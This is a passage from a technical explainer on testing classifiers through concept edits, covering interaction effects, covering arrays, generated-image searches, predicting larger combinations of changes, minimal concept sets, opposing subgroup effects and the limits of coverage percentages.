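In a third experiment, Zablocki and colleagues examined a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young". Most concepts had little effect alone, but some had much larger effects together.

| Concepts edited | Effect on the answer "old" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 2.0 |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 6.5 |
| Glasses | 11.5 |
| Hairline and wrinkles | 8.2 |
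| Glasses and wrinkles | 24.1 |
| Glasses and hairline | 24.6 |
| All three | 26.0 |

Glasses and a receding hairline together have an effect of 24.6 points, while their separate effects add up to 13.5. Some of the extra effect may come from unintended changes, since the editor had to alter more of the face. The researchers combined only concepts that had each flipped at least 5% of answers towards the expected class on their own. This keeps the number of combinations small, but it would miss concepts that have an effect only when they occur together.

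### Covering arrays

Twenty yes/no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A tester can't run them all, but eight tests can cover every pair of values. For any two concepts, at least one test has both, one has neither, one has only the first, and one has only the second.

To build such a set, the tester leaves all 20 concepts out of the first test. She then puts each concept in exactly four of the other seven tests, choosing a different group of four for each concept. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, which is more than enough for 20 concepts. Any two concepts share at least one test, because four plus four is more than seven. Each also appears in a test without the other, because their groups of four differ.

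Software testers call this a *covering array*. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with nine tests for four settings, two with three possible values and two with two. It also lists tools that build larger arrays, such as ACTS and PICT.

A smaller array for a hypothetical pedestrian detector uses five tests to cover every pair of values for any two of four concepts. Testing every combination of the four concepts would take 16 tests.

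| Test | Night | Rain | Reflective vest | Bicycle | Pedestrian detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the model misses pedestrians without a vest at night. It fails test 4, but three pairs of values occur only in that test: no vest at night, no vest in the rain, and no vest with a bicycle. Any of these pairs could be the cause, as could a combination of three or four values. The tester can run three more tests, each containing only one of the pairs. If the model passes all three, the failure requires a combination of more than two values.

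The array can't measure the effect of night either. The model detects the pedestrian in two of the three night tests and both daytime tests, but the figures for rain and bicycles are the same. No two of the five tests differ in only one concept, so none form a counterfactual pair. To measure an effect, the tester needs such pairs or a balanced factorial design.

Covering arrays are also a poor way to find failures that require several specific values. A failure that depends on one type of blur at one strength and one type of typo at another involves four values, and an array that covers every pair may not include all four together. Wan and Wang varied the type and strength of an image change and of a text change, and built arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair of values. For the Qwen models, these arrays found 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Running the strongest changes first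 found 65% to 68% with the same number of tests, and an order based on other models' failures found about 80%.

### Searching combinations with generated images

Metzen and colleagues used combinatorial testing in 2023 to search for rare situations where image classifiers fail. Experts listed the attributes to vary and their possible values. A program chose combinations that covered every pair of values from different attributes, or every larger group of a chosen size, and put each combination into a sentence. Stable Diffusion generated several pictures from each sentence. The researchers ranked the combinations by the classifier's median score for the correct class, so a few badly drawn pictures would not determine the ranking.

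One study found specific kinds of minivan pictures that one classifier often labelled as a snowplough, another as a pickup truck and a third as a police van. Earlier work with generated images had mostly varied one attribute at a time, so it would have missed failures that occur only when several attributes are combined.

The pictures for different combinations are separate images rather than edited versions of the same one. A low score therefore shows where a classifier does badly, but not which attribute is responsible. The score can also be low because the generator drew something that really does look like a pickup truck. Metzen and colleagues wrote their prompts carefully to limit this. A tester could now follow up by using an image editor to change one attribute at a time in the misclassified pictures.

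*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes another approach, *LV-CIT*, for classifiers that give an image several labels. LV-CIT pastes known objects together into images that cover every combination of a chosen number of labels. Because the objects are known, the labels are more certain, but the pasted objects may look unlike anything in a real photograph.

### Predicting the larger combinations

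*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests small combinations of changes and predicts the results for larger ones. In one example, an image can change in scale, contrast and blur, each with six levels including "no change". Of the 6³ = 216 combinations, one has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. TestifAI tests the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results for the other 125.

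Because changes often interact, TestifAI trains a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the results it has. Multiplication would be enough if the changes acted independently. A classifier that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time after three separate changes would then be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time after all three.

The researchers tested this on four image models and a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. They report that errors in average accuracy over groups of combinations were below 7 percentage points. For combinations with all three changes at level 3 or above, none of which TestifAI had run, the largest error was 10.9 points. The method avoided 58% to 83% of the model runs, partly by stopping a test once its result had settled.

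More than 90% of the 216 individual estimates were within 10 points of the true value. The 216 include 91 combinations used for training, where errors should be small. If all the larger errors were among the 125 combinations not used for training, up to 17% of the predictions for those combinations could be more than 10 points off.

The savings grow with the number of changes. Four changes have 1,296 combinations, of which only 171 involve two changes or fewer. But the predictions will be wrong if three changes together have an effect that doesn't show up in any pair of them. Arif and colleagues recommend running a few larger combinations when this seems likely. The user chooses the changes, so TestifAI can't discover one the user left out. Because it predicts average accuracy, it also can't identify the individual inputs that fail on only a few combinations.

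### When either concept is enough

Two listed concepts can substitute for each other, like the oven and the fridge in the kitchen example. Suppose a moderation model hides any comment that contains an insult or a threat, and the tester starts with a comment that contains both.

| Version of the comment | Decision |
|---|---|
| Insult and threat (original) | Hide |
| Threat only | Hide |
| Insult only | Hide |
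| Neither | Show |

Removing either one alone changes nothing, so she has to remove them together, or start with a harmless comment and add one of them.

This may explain why GIFT measured an effect of only 24 to 37 points for "metal object", compared with 62 to 63 for "cyan object", even though the classifier that detected metal objects followed exactly that rule. Many of the scenes probably contain several metal objects, so removing one leaves the answer unchanged.

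Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for whole sets of concepts instead. They define two kinds:

- An *abductive* set is enough to keep the decision. If the tester keeps these concepts and erases all the others, the decision stays the same.
- A *contrastive* set is enough to change the decision. If the tester erases these concepts and keeps all the others, the decision changes.

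Both kinds of set must be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller subset would do. For the comment, the abductive sets are {insult} and {threat}, and the only contrastive set is {insult, threat}. If the model instead hid only comments that contained both, the sets would swap, because it would take both concepts to keep the decision and erasing either would change it.

The researchers used lists of 150 to 300 concepts, and 300 concepts form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets, too many to search one by one. To reduce the work, they assumed that putting an erased concept back never moves the model away from its original answer, so each candidate set needs only one run. The assumption can fail if a concept counts against the answer. For example, suppose a model hides a comment that contains an insult, a threat and an apology, because an apology offsets an insult but not a threat. If only the insult is kept, the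 model still hides the comment, but it shows the comment once the apology is put back.

The researchers erased concepts from the classifiers' activations instead of editing images, so their method needs access to the internals. For each of the four model behaviours they examined most closely, such as correctly recognising cars, at least one way of erasing concepts needed no more than five sets of concepts to account for all the images. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more images than larger sets.

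Some of the sets were strange. One set for recognising ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and "fairy" alone was enough for recognising farmland. The classifier may rely on odd cues, or the direction labelled "sausage" may represent something else, and editing the images would help to settle which. Canizales and colleagues suggest that errors in matching activations to words may explain some of the implausible sets for another classifier.

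A tester with black-box access and a short list of concepts can look for redundant causes more simply. She removes all the listed concepts at once and, if the decision changes, restores each one on its own. With eight concepts, this takes nine edited versions. Any concept that brings back the original decision is enough to produce it in that context. If none does, she can try pairs.

### Opposite effects in different inputs

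The choice of starting inputs can hide an effect too. Suppose a tester puts men's and women's names on 500 nursing résumés and 500 engineering résumés.

| Résumés | Only the woman accepted | Only the man accepted | Net effect of a woman's name | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 40 | 10 | +6 points | 18 |
| Engineering | 10 | 40 | −6 points | 18 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 0 points | 0 |

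Each group's result is far above the usual threshold of 3.84, but the pooled result gives no evidence of an effect. The average would have been +3.6 points if 80% of the résumés had been for nursing, and −3.6 if 80% had been for engineering. An average effect therefore means little unless the tester states which inputs it covers.

If random changes in the model's answers don't account for the 100 discordant pairs, the model may favour women in some kinds of résumé and men in others, which the average would not show. The tester can compare the pairs that favour women with those that favour men and look for a difference, such as the type of job. She should then check any difference she finds on new résumés, because if she compares enough features, some will differ by chance.

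The results for glasses in GIFT show a small effect of this kind. Glasses moved the answer towards "old" in 16.0% of faces and towards "young" in 4.5%, a net effect of 11.5 points. The changes towards "young" could be real or could come from bad edits.

### Can a percentage describe coverage?

A coverage percentage depends on what the tester counts. The eight tests in the covering array reach 100% of the pairs of values for 20 concepts but only 0.0008% of the possible combinations of all 20.

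A percentage can be meaningful for starting inputs because the tester can sample them at random. If a name changes no decisions on 1,000 randomly chosen résumés, she can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 0.3% of decisions on résumés from the same source. She can't sample concepts at random because nobody has a complete list of them. The number of concepts also depends on how she divides them, since six differently worded gender edits can count as six concepts or as one.

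*RACC* (2026), a set of coverage measures for safety tests of language models, avoids the problem by fixing the list in advance. One measure is the share of predefined groups of similar texts that the tests reach, and another concerns pairs of concepts. These measures are useful for comparing two sets of tests against the same list. However, the groups come from a calibration set of example texts, so tests can reach every group and still miss a topic that the examples leave out.

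A tester can sometimes show that her list of concepts is incomplete. If two inputs have the same value for every listed concept and the model consistently treats them differently, something not on the list must matter. Finding no such pair doesn't show that the list is complete, because an important feature may not vary among her inputs.

Researchers can also plant known causes and count how many a method finds. GIFT found 11 out of 12, and the automated search found 34 out of 40 hidden biases. These rates show how well a method finds causes like the planted ones, but causes that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find.

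Comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many concepts are missing from both. Suppose tests confirm effects for 20 concepts on an expert's list and 15 on a language model's list, with 10 on both. The language model's list includes half of the expert's 20. If it also includes half of all the concepts that matter, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so five are missing. But lists from experts and language models tend to omit the same concepts, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, so more than five are probably missing.
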